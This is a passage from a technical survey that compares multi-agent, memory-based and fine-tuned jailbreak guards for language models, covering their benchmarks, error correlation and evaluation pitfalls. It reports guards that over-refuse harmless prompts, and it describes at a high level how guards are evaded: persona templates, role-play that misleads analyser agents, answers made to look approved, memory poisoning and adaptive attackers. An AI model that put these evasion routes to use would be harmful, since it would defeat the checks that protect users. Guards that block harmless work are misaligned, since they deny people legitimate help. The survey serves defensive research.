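According to the paper's abstract, multi-agent systems resist jailbreaks better, "especially by reducing false negatives". In this paper, however, a false negative is a harmless answer that the guard blocks. The extra agents made the guard more lenient, so it also let more harmful answers through, which matches Zeng and colleagues' own figures for GPT-3.5. The drop in blocked harmless answers may also matter less than it seems, because every prompt in the test was an attack. Many of the harmless answers were therefore probably refusals, and replacing one refusal with another makes no difference to the user.

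The JB template makes the target model answer twice, once as ChatGPT and once as an unrestricted persona. Wit and Pang think that the polite first half misled the agents, and that dividing the task may have kept them from seeing the whole. Some of the labels are also debatable. For instance, GPT-4.1 labeled a list of programming languages common in malware as harmful, while the guard passed it as educational.

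### AegisLLM and prompt optimisation

*AegisLLM* (Cai, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), which came out a year after AutoDefense, describes a draft-and-review system. An orchestrator first checks the prompt for forbidden content. If it finds none, a responder writes an answer, and an evaluator reads the prompt and answer together. If the evaluator objects, it returns the prompt and its objection to the orchestrator, which can then send the prompt to a deflector that refuses it.

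In the tests, the deflector returned a stock refusal to open questions, so that step needed no model call. An ordinary prompt takes three calls, and one that the system refuses after a first objection takes four.

Cai and colleagues use DSPy, a software toolkit, to improve the agents' instructions automatically. DSPy runs an agent on labelled prompts, scores its verdicts, and uses the scores to choose which rewritten instructions and worked examples to try next. For the jailbreak tests, it optimised the orchestrator and the evaluator separately. The labelled prompts were 50 attacks from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, and 50 harmless but harmful-looking prompts from PHTest.

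The same two benchmarks supplied the test results. The target model was Llama 3 8B, and a lower StrongREJECT score means less harmful answers:

| Defence | StrongREJECT score | PHTest prompts answered in full | PHTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.078 | 85.8% | 7.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.039 | 80.2% | 13.9% |
| Self-Reminders (safety text added to the prompt) | 0.015 | 32.6% | 55.7% |
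| AegisLLM | 0.038 | 88.5% | 7.9% |

AegisLLM did as well as Llama Guard 3 against the attacks and refused fewer harmless prompts. But it had an advantage because it was optimised on prompts from both benchmarks. The "51% improvement" in the abstract is a drop from the unprotected model's score of 0.078, which was already low, to 0.038 with AegisLLM.

A harder test used the 15 StrongREJECT attacks that worked best on the unprotected model. With five examples each of five attacks, AegisLLM refused 60.7% of prompts across all 15. With examples of all 15, it refused 73.0%, while refusals on PHTest rose from 8.7% to 10.3%. A few examples help against related attacks, but even with examples of every attack, it still failed to refuse more than a quarter of the prompts. AegisLLM also needs correct labels and a new round of optimisation for each update, so it can't learn from live traffic by itself.

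The wording of the instructions can matter a great deal. In a related test, AegisLLM had to treat hazardous questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as forbidden. Optimising the instructions, without changing the number of agents, raised the share of these questions it flagged from 74.0% to 97.9% with Llama 3 8B and from 68.1% to 89.6% with GPT-4o.

Qu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial-Test-Driven Multi-Agent LLM Defense*, add an agent that invents attacks and another that rewrites AutoDefense-style instructions after each failure. The idea is sensible, but the evidence is weak. Attacks succeeded 7.82% of the time with their guard and 7.95% with AutoDefense, a difference of about three answers in 1,950. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that the new guard passed 42.6% of harmful answers. They attribute the gap between 42.6% and 7.82% to different evaluation scopes,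 although both figures concern the same kind of attack on the same set of questions.

### The argument for several agents

The argument for splitting a guard's work among several agents assumes that an agent with a narrow role does its job more carefully, that later agents can correct earlier ones, and that different agents make different mistakes.

Zeng and colleagues found that a single agent with a long list of instructions tends to skip steps, and that splitting the steps into separate calls forces the model to write out each one. Using more agents lowered the attack success rate with all three LLaMA-2 models. GPT-3.5 followed instructions better and had its lowest rate with one agent. Today's models handle long instructions far better than those of 2024, so narrow roles probably help less now.

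A later agent can most plausibly correct an earlier one when it sees something the earlier one didn't. AegisLLM's evaluator sees the answer, which doesn't exist yet when the orchestrator reads the prompt. Cai and colleagues illustrate this with a question about ways to visualise the stages of a cybersecurity incident. The orchestrator lets it through, the evaluator objects that the answer sets out the stages of an attack, and the system refuses. Their setup treats such material as forbidden, but in an ordinary chatbot this would be over-refusal. A single classifier placed after the target model can also check answers, so this advantage doesn't require several agents.

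A later agent may repeat an earlier agent's mistake if it has no new evidence. In Wit and Pang's malware example, the three-agent guard cites the intention analyser's reading in its explanation and accepts the list as educational.

*Evo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well later agents catch a bad answer. A model that reads images and text answered harmful requests from HarmBench, and three further agents decided in turn whether to agree. Among attacks that had fooled the first model, 69% still succeeded when the reviewers were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 76% at 3 billion and 36% at 7 billion. Training the smallest reviewers to resist attacks lowered their rate from 69% to 48%. These are very small models, but three reviewers in a row did not reliably stop the attacks.

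### Combining checkers that make different mistakes

The value of different mistakes can be calculated. Take checkers that each have a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and suppose that their errors are independent. If either of two checkers can block, an attack gets through only when both miss it:

$$\text{detection}=1-0.2^2=96\% \qquad \text{false alarms}=1-0.95^2=9.75\%$$

If both must agree before the guard blocks, the rates are

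$$\text{detection}=0.8^2=64\% \qquad \text{false alarms}=0.05^2=0.25\%$$

A majority of three needs at least two votes to block:

$$\text{detection}=3(0.8^2)(0.2)+0.8^3=89.6\%$$
$$\text{false alarms}=3(0.05^2)(0.95)+0.05^3=0.725\%$$

With two checkers, one rate improves and the other gets worse. Only the majority of three beats a single checker on both.

Now suppose that the checkers sometimes share a blind spot. On a fraction $s$ of prompts they all give the same verdict, as if they were one checker, and on the rest they judge independently. In this simple model, $s$ is also the correlation between their errors on attacks, and likewise on harmless prompts. The table gives detection and false-alarm rates in per cent:

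| Rule | $s=0$ | $s=0.21$ | $s=0.5$ | $s=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two may block | 96.0 / 9.8 | 92.6 / 8.8 | 88.0 / 7.4 | 80.0 / 5.0 |
| Both must agree | 64.0 / 0.3 | 67.4 / 1.2 | 72.0 / 2.6 | 80.0 / 5.0 |
| Majority of three | 89.6 / 0.7 | 87.6 / 1.6 | 84.8 / 2.9 | 80.0 / 5.0 |

At $s=1$, the extra checkers use more compute and bring no benefit. Even at $s=0.21$, the majority vote raises more than twice as many false alarms as it would if the checkers' errors were independent.

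The 0.21 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who measured the average correlation between the errors of ten language models acting as judges. They estimate that the ten are worth about 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula for $n$ judges with average correlation $\rho$ gives the same result:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}=\frac{10}{1+9\times0.21}\approx3.5$$

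At that correlation, any number of judges would be equivalent to at most $1/0.21$, or about 4.8, independent judges. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger correlation among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors are more correlated among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a base architecture. A guard that uses one model for every role is therefore unlikely to benefit much from a vote, although giving each role different instructions may make the errors somewhat less correlated.

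In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the majority didn't always choose it. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The study tested legal questions rather than jailbreak prompts, but shared errors could be a worse problem for guards because an attacker could look for them.

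Adding a different kind of model may not make errors much more independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared specialised decision models with ordinary language models as judges and found that both failed in the same places, so handing cases from one kind to the other helped little.

Zeng and colleagues added Llama Guard as a fourth agent to the LLaMA-2-7b version of AutoDefense. False alarms fell from 37.3% to 6.8%, but attack success rose from 3.1% to 11.1%. With a single LLaMA-2-7b agent, attacks succeeded about as often (10.9%), but the false alarm rate was 17.2%. Adding the trained classifier therefore gave a better trade-off than the single agent, though the four-agent system required several more model calls.

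### Several agents at equal cost

With LLaMA-2-13b, AutoDefense's three-agent guard took 6.95 seconds per answer and the single agent took 2.81. Zeng and colleagues attribute much of the extra time to steps that the single agent skips. The small gain from three agents could therefore come from writing more analysis before the verdict rather than from dividing the work. A fairer test would give the single agent as much computation, for example by having it judge each answer several times and taking a vote.

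The studies that control for computation deal with general tasks, not jailbreak detection. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave a single agent and a team of agents the same number of reasoning tokens to answer questions that require combining several facts. The single agent consistently matched or beat the team.

The paper explains this with a result from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let $T$ be the full text, $S$ a summary that one agent writes from it, and $L$ the right verdict. With $I$ for the information that one quantity carries about another,

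$$I(L;S)\le I(L;T)$$

An agent that sees only the summary can't have more information about the right verdict than one that sees the full text, and the summary may leave out the detail that matters.

This argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of what it reads. The paper predicts that teams become competitive when the agent doesn't, and jailbreak prompts are worded to make models misread them. A plain statement of the request might then be more useful than the original prompt, despite containing less information. This is the best theoretical reason to expect guarding to differ from general reasoning tasks. But AutoDefense's single-agent version also judges only the answer and can infer the request before giving a verdict, so this benefit may not need separate calls.

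*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared an optimised planner–executor team with a single optimised agent, holding the total number of model calls fixed. The team scored 0.015 higher, a difference well within chance ($p=0.80$). Even with two to three times as much computation, the team tied with the single agent at 0.739.

*PACE* (2026) pools 358 comparisons between multi-agent systems and a single pass by one model. The multi-agent systems scored 0.032 lower on average and scored higher in 37% of the comparisons. One study supplied about half of the data, and giving every study equal weight shrinks the deficit to 0.010.

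In experiments by Tran and Kiela, teams outscored a single agent by 0.077 when the limit was 100 reasoning tokens, which cut the single agent's reasoning short, but the single agent did better at 500 tokens and above. Teams also did well on financial searches that agents could carry out in parallel, and badly on planning and software tasks with dependent steps. AutoDefense resembles the planning and software tasks because its steps also depend on one another.

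Splitting a guard's work among several agents has no demonstrated advantage over using one agent with the same model and the same amount of computation. An operator with a working single-agent guard would probably do better to improve the guard's instructions or try a stronger model before adding agents.

### Delay and misled agents

In a pipeline, the delays add up because each agent waits for the one before it. With AutoDefense, the user also can't start reading while the target model is still writing. Voters can run in parallel, which reduces the delay to that of the slowest voter, but the operator still pays for every call.

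Qu and colleagues compared a single judge with their full set of agents on two models. The full set took 3.32 seconds instead of 1.38 with GPT-3.5, and 3.87 instead of 1.57 with GPT-4.1. Attack success was identical, but the intervals they report imply only 12 attacks per model, too few to detect anything but a large difference. They suggest calling the full set only when the first check is uncertain. This would save time on most prompts, but it depends on the first check's confidence being reliable, because an attack that it confidently misjudged would never reach the other agents.

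Every agent that reads the prompt gives the attacker another model to mislead. A role-play prompt could persuade an intention analyser that the request is fiction, and a judge that relies on this analysis would repeat the mistake. Pan and colleagues warn that one compromised agent can pass harmful instructions to the rest of a system, and that a lone guard is a single point of failure. Whether more agents help depends partly on the rule for combining their decisions. The attacker has to fool every agent if any one of them can block the prompt, but only one agent if all must agree to block it.

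AutoDefense withholds the prompt from the guard, which blocks the most direct way to influence it, but an attacker could still do so indirectly. Zeng and colleagues assume that an attacker controls only the prompt and can't change the answer directly. But the attacker could use the prompt to ask the target model for text that makes the answer look educational or already approved. The JB template had a similar effect by putting a proper refusal before the harmful part, without any text addressed to the guard.

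## How the guards are tested

A guard can do well in one kind of test and badly in another. Most tests of jailbreak guards follow one of five designs or combine several of them:

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of attacks | How many known attacks the guard catches | False alarms |
| Attacks mixed with harmless prompts | The trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms | New attack methods |
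| Attack family kept out of the memory | Whether the stored entries help against an unfamiliar method | How quickly the guard learns |
| Cold-start stream | How many attacks succeed before the guard learns to stop them | Attackers who react to the guard |
| Adaptive attack | How the guard holds up when the attacker learns from its replies | Attackers more skilled than the one in the test |

### Tests that contain only attacks

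Suppose that a test consists of $N$ attacks and the guard flags a share $R$ of them. With no harmless prompts, there can be no false alarms, so

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{RN}{N}=R \qquad \text{precision}=\frac{RN}{RN}=1 \qquad F_1=\frac{2\times1\times R}{1+R}=\frac{2R}{1+R}$$

When every test prompt is an attack, F1 adds no information to the detection rate, but it is usually higher. A detection rate of 0.41 becomes an F1 of 0.58, which is about the largest increase possible. A guard that blocks every prompt, including harmless ones, scores 1.00 on both measures.

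The main comparison of MAAG with other guards seems to be a test of this kind. Leng and colleagues made 850 prompts with each attack method, all from harmful requests, and report both accuracy and F1. In MAAG's rows, an accuracy of 0.95 goes with an F1 of 0.97, and 0.32 with 0.48, which fits the formula. Most rows for the other guards fit too, but a filter that flags improbable text scores 0.95 on both measures against Base64, so some rows may have been calculated differently.

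The table's averages also mix the two measures. For attacks built for Llama3-8B, the separate averages work out as follows:

| Guard | Average accuracy | Average F1 | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAAG | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama Guard | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

Mixing F1 scores with accuracy makes MAAG's lead look smaller, because F1 raises Llama Guard's low scores more than MAAG's high ones. Leng and colleagues describe the lead as a 44% increase, but it would be 61% on accuracy alone, and neither figure measures false alarms.

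Leng and colleagues also tested MAAG on three collections that include harmless prompts, and they describe its false alarms as rare. They don't report the other guards' false-alarm rates on these collections, so these tests don't show whether MAAG raises fewer false alarms than they do.

### How rare attacks change the picture

A guard that blocks every prompt can still score well on a test that includes only a few harmless ones. Leng and colleagues count 2,100 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones in the WildJailbreak collection, so blocking every prompt would give an accuracy of 91% and an F1 of 0.95.

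In ordinary use, most prompts are harmless. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and that a guard has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Out of a million prompts, it flags:

| | Prompts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 950 |
| Harmless prompts | 999,000 | 9,990 |

Only 8.7% of the flagged prompts are attacks. If the guard refuses everything it flags, it blocks more than ten harmless prompts for every attack it stops. In a test with 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts, the same guard would flag 950 attacks and 10 harmless prompts, for a precision of 99%.

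For half of the flagged prompts to be attacks, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Few tests are large enough to measure a rate that low. Choi and colleagues used 320 harmless prompts with HarmBench, and they calculate that even with zero errors on those prompts, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2% at the usual 95% confidence level. By the same method, showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take nearly 4,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

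Choi and colleagues' version of F1 avoids the problem of the mix. With $d$ for the detection rate and $a$ for the share of harmless prompts that the guard allows, it is

$$F_1=\frac{2da}{d+a}$$

A guard that blocks everything has $a=0$ and scores 0. The guard in the example scores 0.97 no matter how rare attacks are, which makes it easier to compare tests with different proportions of attacks. But the score doesn't show that over 90% of the flagged prompts in the example are harmless, so an operator still needs an estimate of how common attacks are.

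### XSTest and other over-refusal sets

The false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless prompts the test contains. XSTest uses harmless prompts that contain alarming words. It also includes plainly harmful requests to catch guards that allow everything, since such a guard would never raise a false alarm.

Those harmful requests have no jailbreak wrapper, so blocking them doesn't show that a guard can detect jailbreak prompts. Reported prompt counts for XSTest also differ. Leng and colleagues list 250 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, while Choi and colleagues count 200 harmful ones, so Leng and colleagues may have swapped the figures.

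OR-Bench's harmless prompts come from a language model, and its hard set causes far more refusals than XSTest does. Choi and colleagues tested three trained classifiers on both sets and on the harmless requests they had generated for HarmBench. These are the false-alarm rates, in per cent:

| Guard | Requests written for HarmBench | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 18.7 |
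| WildGuard | 12.2 | 1.2 | 73.9 |
| GuardReasoner | 6.9 | 5.6 | 72.2 |

WildGuard raises the fewest false alarms of the three guards on XSTest but the most on the other two sets. Reporting results on only one of these sets could give a very misleading impression of how often a guard over-refuses.

XSTest mainly checks how a guard handles alarming words. A guard that recognises wrappers also needs testing on harmless role-play, code and translation, such as the screenwriter's request for dialogue. Choi and colleagues' HarmBench test probably doesn't include such prompts. Llama Guard 3 had the same false-alarm rate in all six attack tests, which suggests that the harmless prompts stayed the same and had no wrappers. A guard that flagged every disguised prompt could do very well on that test and still block the screenwriter's request.

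### Overlap between the memory and the test

If test prompts are already in a guard's memory, a high score may show only that the guard can find exact copies. Trained classifiers have the same problem when test prompts appear in their training data, but memory lookup is especially good at finding copies.

Leng and colleagues don't say what MAAG's memory contained at the start of the main tests or whether they kept the test prompts out of it. They also measured MAAG after one, five and ten rounds of attacks and found that its detection improved, but they don't say whether each round used new prompts. If later rounds repeated earlier prompts, some of the improvement came from recognising stored prompts.

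Removing exact copies still leaves test prompts that share a harmful request, a template or a generating tool with prompts in the memory. Choi and colleagues used different harmful requests for the memory and the main tests, but they generated the attacks for both with the same tools and attacker model. The results therefore show how Membrane handles new harmful requests made with familiar attack methods.

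Hu and Hooi's cold-start stream prevents this kind of leakage because the system answers each prompt using only rules it learned from earlier ones. Later prompts can still resemble earlier ones, but this also happens when real attackers reuse a template.

### Keeping an attack family out of the memory

To test a guard on an unfamiliar method, researchers can leave one attack family out of the memory. Choi and colleagues' transfer tests did this with a fixed memory. They also ran a version in which Membrane could learn during the test:

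1. They built the memory from five attacks, using 28 harmful requests from HarmBench and their harmless counterparts.
2. They sent Membrane 320 prompts made with the sixth attack and 320 harmless prompts, in random order.
3. Membrane judged each prompt before it could learn from it.
4. A model from a different family reviewed the result without seeing the correct labels, and Membrane updated its memory.
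5. They repeated the stream in 15 random orders.

Membrane's main test gave the system the correct labels, a weakness that the review in step 4 addresses. When Choi and colleagues supplied the correct labels here too, the final F1 changed by at most 1.6 points for any attack.

The table compares a frozen memory with the final part of the learning stream. Each cell gives missed attacks and then false alarms, in per cent:

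| Attack kept out | Frozen memory | Near the end of the stream |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 17.2 / 5.0 | 16.4 / 5.1 |
| PAP | 46.6 / 2.5 | 27.0 / 5.4 |
| TAP | 15.9 / 2.8 | 8.0 / 4.5 |
| ReNeLLM | 13.4 / 2.8 | 3.2 / 3.6 |
| FlipAttack | 15.0 / 5.0 | 0.7 / 4.8 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 32.8 / 2.5 | 20.7 / 3.8 |

This is good evidence that a memory can learn a new attack during use. False alarms rose more on AgentHarm, from 5.1% to 17.0%, while missed PAP attacks fell from 73.9% to 34.5%.

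The result for PAIR barely changed, perhaps because the memory contained attacks from TAP, which works in a similar way. Leaving one attack out of the memory doesn't test a guard on an unfamiliar attack if the memory still contains a similar one.

Half of the prompts in these streams were attacks, and each attack had a harmless counterpart. If only one in 1,000 prompts were an attack, Membrane would have far fewer chances to learn about a new attack method. The reviewing model would also judge many more harmless prompts and could make more mistakes that end up in the memory.

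### The order and mixture of a stream

A guard's average result on a cold-start stream depends on the stream's length and variety. For example, a guard that always misses the first attack from a new family and catches the rest would miss one of 520 attacks (0.2%) if they all came from one family. It would miss 26 of 520 (5%) if the stream had 20 attacks from each of 26 families.

Hu and Hooi include the guard's early failures in their average, while Choi and colleagues' learning results cover only the final part of the stream. An operator needs both figures, because the early failures show how much harm a new attack could do before the guard adapts.

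Hu and Hooi presented the prompts in each attack family in one fixed order. If the first successful attack produces a broad rule, the system may block everything that follows, whereas a narrower rule might let several more attacks through. Shuffling the prompts and repeating the test, as Choi and colleagues did, shows how much the result depends on the order.

Hu and Hooi describe a stream that contains both attacks and harmless prompts, but they ran each attack family separately, so there were no long gaps between similar attacks. In mixed traffic, a system could merge or delete a memory entry before the attack it describes comes back.

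A more realistic test would mix several attack families with a much larger number of harmless prompts and repeat the run with the prompts in different orders. It would also measure false alarms throughout, since a mistaken rule may affect only later prompts.

### Refusal phrases and model judges

Searching for refusal phrases can count a confused or irrelevant answer as a successful attack. It can also count a harmful answer as a refusal, for instance if it mentions in passing that the activity is "illegal", a word on Hu and Hooi's list.

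The scoring method can change which defence looks better. In Hu and Hooi's FlipAttack test, AutoDefense did better than AegisLLM when responses were scored by refusal phrases, but AegisLLM did much better when GPT-4o-mini rated them.

A model judge usually gives a better estimate of harm, but judges can disagree. Choi and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge in their original tests, then checked its results by giving 14,584 stored judging tasks to GPT-5-Mini. On AgentHarm, no guard's error rates changed by more than 0.3 percentage points. On HarmBench, the measured attack success rate for the unprotected model was 10.4 points higher with the new judge, mainly because it classified more encoded answers as compliance. Judges may therefore need extra checking when answers are in code or a cipher.

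### Attackers who learn from the guard's replies

Researchers often run adaptive attack tools such as PAIR and TAP against the unprotected model, save the resulting prompts and test every guard on them. Choi and colleagues did this so that all the guards would face the same attacks. This method makes the comparison fairer, but the tools can't adapt their prompts to the guard.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tests attackers that can react to a defender's replies. In its benchmark, one language model makes up to 15 attempts to mislead another and sees how the defending model replied to earlier attempts. The defending model has no record of those attempts.

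The benchmark has 21 tasks, mostly about prompt injection and leaks of private data. In one, the defending model decides whether to accept a conference paper, and the attacker controls the authors' reply to the reviewers. The attack succeeds if the model accepts a paper whose scores are too low. In another, a coding assistant must not reveal a previous user's password. The tested models have no separate jailbreak guard, so the attack success rates don't apply directly to guarded systems, but they show how much the number of attempts matters.

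Jain and colleagues used three models as both attackers and defenders. The table gives the attack success rate for each defender, in per cent, when only the first attempts count:

| Attempts counted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 13.0 |
| 15 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 16.8 |

A test that stopped after one attempt would have found almost no weaknesses. The success rate was still rising after 15 attempts, so an attacker who kept trying might do better. Jain and colleagues report a slightly higher range of 8.3–19.0% after 15 rounds in the abstract they published with ICML, a machine-learning conference.

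In a separate test on three tasks, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 trials. Attackers without that history had the same number of attempts but succeeded in none of their 36 trials, so repetition alone doesn't explain the increase.

The defender's access to history also affects the results. When Jain and colleagues let the defending model keep the conversation, the attack success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5%, with the attacker's instructions unchanged. The model had a record of one conversation rather than a memory of past attacks, but a guard could probably also learn from a user's failed attempts. Hu and Hooi's system writes a rule only after an attack succeeds, so an attacker could fail many times without adding anything to the system's memory.

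Jain and colleagues also replayed 62 successful series of prompts. The prompts worked again in 67% of trials against their original target, but in only 12% against the other models. A guard can therefore look much safer than it is if it is tested only with attacks developed against a different system.

The results also depend on the attacker. Across all three defenders, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 16.8% of trials as the attacker and GPT-5.4 in 5.4%. A low success rate may mean that the attacker is weak or refuses to write certain attacks.

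The scoring rule affects the result even in this benchmark, which mostly checks answers with program code. The main rule counted 108 successful attacks in 945 trials. A broader rule that counted any forbidden text, even when quoted in a refusal, gave 152. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted slightly more attacks than GPT-5.4 under the main rule, but fewer under the broader one.

Adaptive attacks have repeatedly broken published defences that did well on fixed attack sets. Guards with an attack memory have had little adaptive testing, and EvoDefense's adaptive test used an attack tool that its guard had already trained against.

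In another poisoning test, Choi and colleagues let an attacker write false entries directly into Membrane's memory. At the higher of two poisoning rates, the false-alarm rate rose from 10.8% to 32.1%. Giving unverified entries a tenth of the normal weight in searches brought it back to 10.8%. However, a real entry about a new attack would also have little influence until someone verified it.

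## Memory and multi-agent guards against a single classifier

An attack memory can include attacks recorded yesterday, so comparing it with a classifier trained last year tests both the design of the guards and the age of their examples. To separate the two effects, researchers have to train the classifier on the same attacks that they store in the memory.

### Which classifiers the published tests include

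Most tests of memory guards leave this comparison out:

| Memory guard | Compared with | Did a trained classifier get the same attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| MAAG | Five detectors, mostly from 2023 and 2024, including the first Llama Guard | No |
| Hu and Hooi's system | Other multi-agent guards and general safety instructions | No trained classifier in the test |
| SafetyMem | Six defences that alter the prompt, add instructions or analyse intent | No trained classifier in the test |
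| Membrane | Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, GuardReasoner and several other guards | Only in a separate test |

MAAG updates its memory after each detection, while Llama Guard stays as Meta released it, so part of MAAG's lead may come from newer examples. When Wang and colleagues tested SafetyMem, they used Llama Guard 3, a trained classifier, to decide which attacks had succeeded. They could also have tested it as a competing guard, ideally after fine-tuning it on SafetyMem's 858 recorded attacks.

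In Membrane's main test, the competing memory guard, RAD, started with the same recorded prompts as Membrane, but the three classifiers didn't.

### What the memory adds to MAAG

Leng and colleagues also ran MAAG without its memory lookup and without its agents. The table shows detection rates, in per cent, for attacks built for Llama 2 7B. The averages are calculated from the published figures.

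| Version | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | DrAttack | Base64 | Zulu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and GPT-4o-mini agents | 99 | 98 | 76 | 65 | 60 | 19 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini agents alone | 93 | 96 | 57 | 75 | 88 | 16 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4 agents alone | 97 | 96 | 70 | 76 | 97 | 34 | 78.3 |
| Memory alone | 76 | 95 | 72 | 55 | 0 | 3 | 50.2 |

The agents are clearly indispensable, as Leng and colleagues claim. They say the same of the memory, but on average it made no difference to the detection rate here. It raised the rate by 19 percentage points against PAIR but lowered it by 28 points against Base64. The lookup missed every Base64 prompt, and one of the agents receives the lookup's result, so the wrong label may have skewed that agent's output. Using a stronger model for the agents improved detection more than adding the memory did. The table doesn't report false alarms, which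 the memory might have reduced.

### Rapid Response

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a guard can learn from very few examples of a new attack. Their approach has three steps:

1. The operator notices a new attack and records one or a few examples.
2. A language model writes many variants of them, applying the same method to other harmful requests.
3. The operator uses the variants to update the guard.

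Fine-tuning a classifier that reads the prompt worked best of several ways to use attack variants written by a language model. After seeing one example of each attack strategy, the classifier cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on attacks like the ones it had seen, and by more than 15 on unfamiliar variants. The results depended on how many variants the language model wrote and how good they were.

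The target models and attacks are from 2024, so the exact factors are mainly of historical interest. But the method lets a language model produce labelled examples once someone has spotted the attack, which weakens the common argument for memories that retraining requires a large collection of such examples. Chen and colleagues' SCR also applies a new attack to many requests, but it stores the results for retrieval instead of training on them.

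### Membrane against a retrained classifier

In an appendix, Choi and colleagues report the fairest published comparison. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, the model that Membrane uses as its guard, on the same recorded prompts that fill Membrane's memory. For each test, they trained on five of the six attacks and tested on the sixth.

The table shows results on HarmBench, in per cent. The averages for missed attacks with Membrane are calculated from the results for each attack.

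| Guard | Missed attacks, average | False alarms, range | F1, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier, fixed during the test | 0.9 | 17.5–20.4 | 88.9 |
| Membrane, memory fixed during the test | 23.5 | 2.5–5.0 | 84.8 |
| Membrane, learning during the test | 12.7 | 3.6–5.4 | 90.9 |

With both guards fixed, the classifier has the higher F1. Membrane overtakes it only by learning from the new attack during the test, while the classifier stays fixed. If the operator had retrained the classifier halfway through on the prompts Membrane had already processed, the classifier might have regained the lead. The result shows that learning during use helps, but not that a memory is a better way to learn than retraining.

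The guards also make different mistakes. The classifier misses almost no attacks but blocks nearly one harmless prompt in five. Its F1 hardly varies between attacks, and Choi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made it more likely to refuse prompts in general instead of teaching it to recognise the new attack. If so, raising the classifier's blocking threshold might remove many of the false alarms but let some attacks through. Comparing the guards directly would require setting that threshold so that both raise the same number of false alarms.

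Choi and colleagues also write that whether Membrane or fine-tuning does better depends on whether the attacks are familiar. Membrane does better on unfamiliar attacks, so fine-tuning presumably did better on attacks in its training data.

They then tried the fine-tuned classifiers on harmless prompts from other researchers, and on plainly harmful requests from XSTest:

| Guard | False alarms, XSTest | False alarms, OR-Bench hard set | Harmful XSTest prompts blocked |
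|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without memory | 16.0% | 56.9% | 89.5% |
| Qwen3-8B with Membrane | 9.1% | 33.5% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned for familiar attacks | 26.9% | 65.0% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned for the new-attack test | 52.5% | 94.1% | 99.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2.8% | 18.7% | 82.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, fine-tuned for familiar attacks | 4.4% | 30.4% | 92.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, fine-tuned for the new-attack test | 23.0% | 85.1% | 97.6% |

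Choi and colleagues emphasise how badly fine-tuning can go. A guard that blocks 94% of a set of harmless prompts is useless to people who ask such questions. But after fine-tuning for familiar attacks, Llama Guard 3 does better than Membrane in all three columns. Fine-tuning can therefore work well or very badly, depending on the starting model and the training examples. Even among the versions of Qwen3-8B trained for familiar attacks, the false alarm rate on XSTest ranged from 3.2% to 38.3%.

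A memory limits this kind of damage because a new entry affects only the prompts that retrieve it, while fine-tuning changes the weights the classifier uses for every prompt. A memory can also be updated between prompts instead of at each release like a classifier, which matters most in the first hours of a new attack.

### Test-Time Immunization

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Immunization*, combine a memory with retraining. They cite Rapid Response as evidence that a few harmful examples are enough, but they train during use, and they train the target model as well as the detector. Their system, TIM, works like this:

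1. The target model answers the prompt.
2. A small classifier reads the model's hidden state at an extra token after the answer and decides whether the answer is harmful.
3. If it is, TIM stores the prompt together with a refusal.
4. TIM trains the target model to give refusals to the stored prompts, mixing in ordinary questions and answers so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything.
5. TIM also uses the stored cases to train the detector further.

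Training the target model could disturb a detector that reads that model's hidden states. Yu and colleagues avoid this by taking the hidden state from a middle layer and training only the layers after it.

They tested TIM against I-FSJ, a text attack that puts examples of a model complying with harmful requests into the prompt. These are the results, in per cent:

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
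| Attack success, no defence | 99.2 | 94.3 |
| Attack success, TIM | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Attack success, TIM, second half of the test | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary prompts refused, no defence | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary prompts refused, TIM | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Detection rate of TIM's detector | 100.0 | 40.0 |

TIM has little left to detect once the target model starts refusing, so its detection rate of 40% is less poor than it looks. If the test contained 520 attacks, as in Yu and colleagues' timing test, about five succeeded against Llama 3 and the detector caught two of them. In that case, two examples would have been enough to stop the rest.

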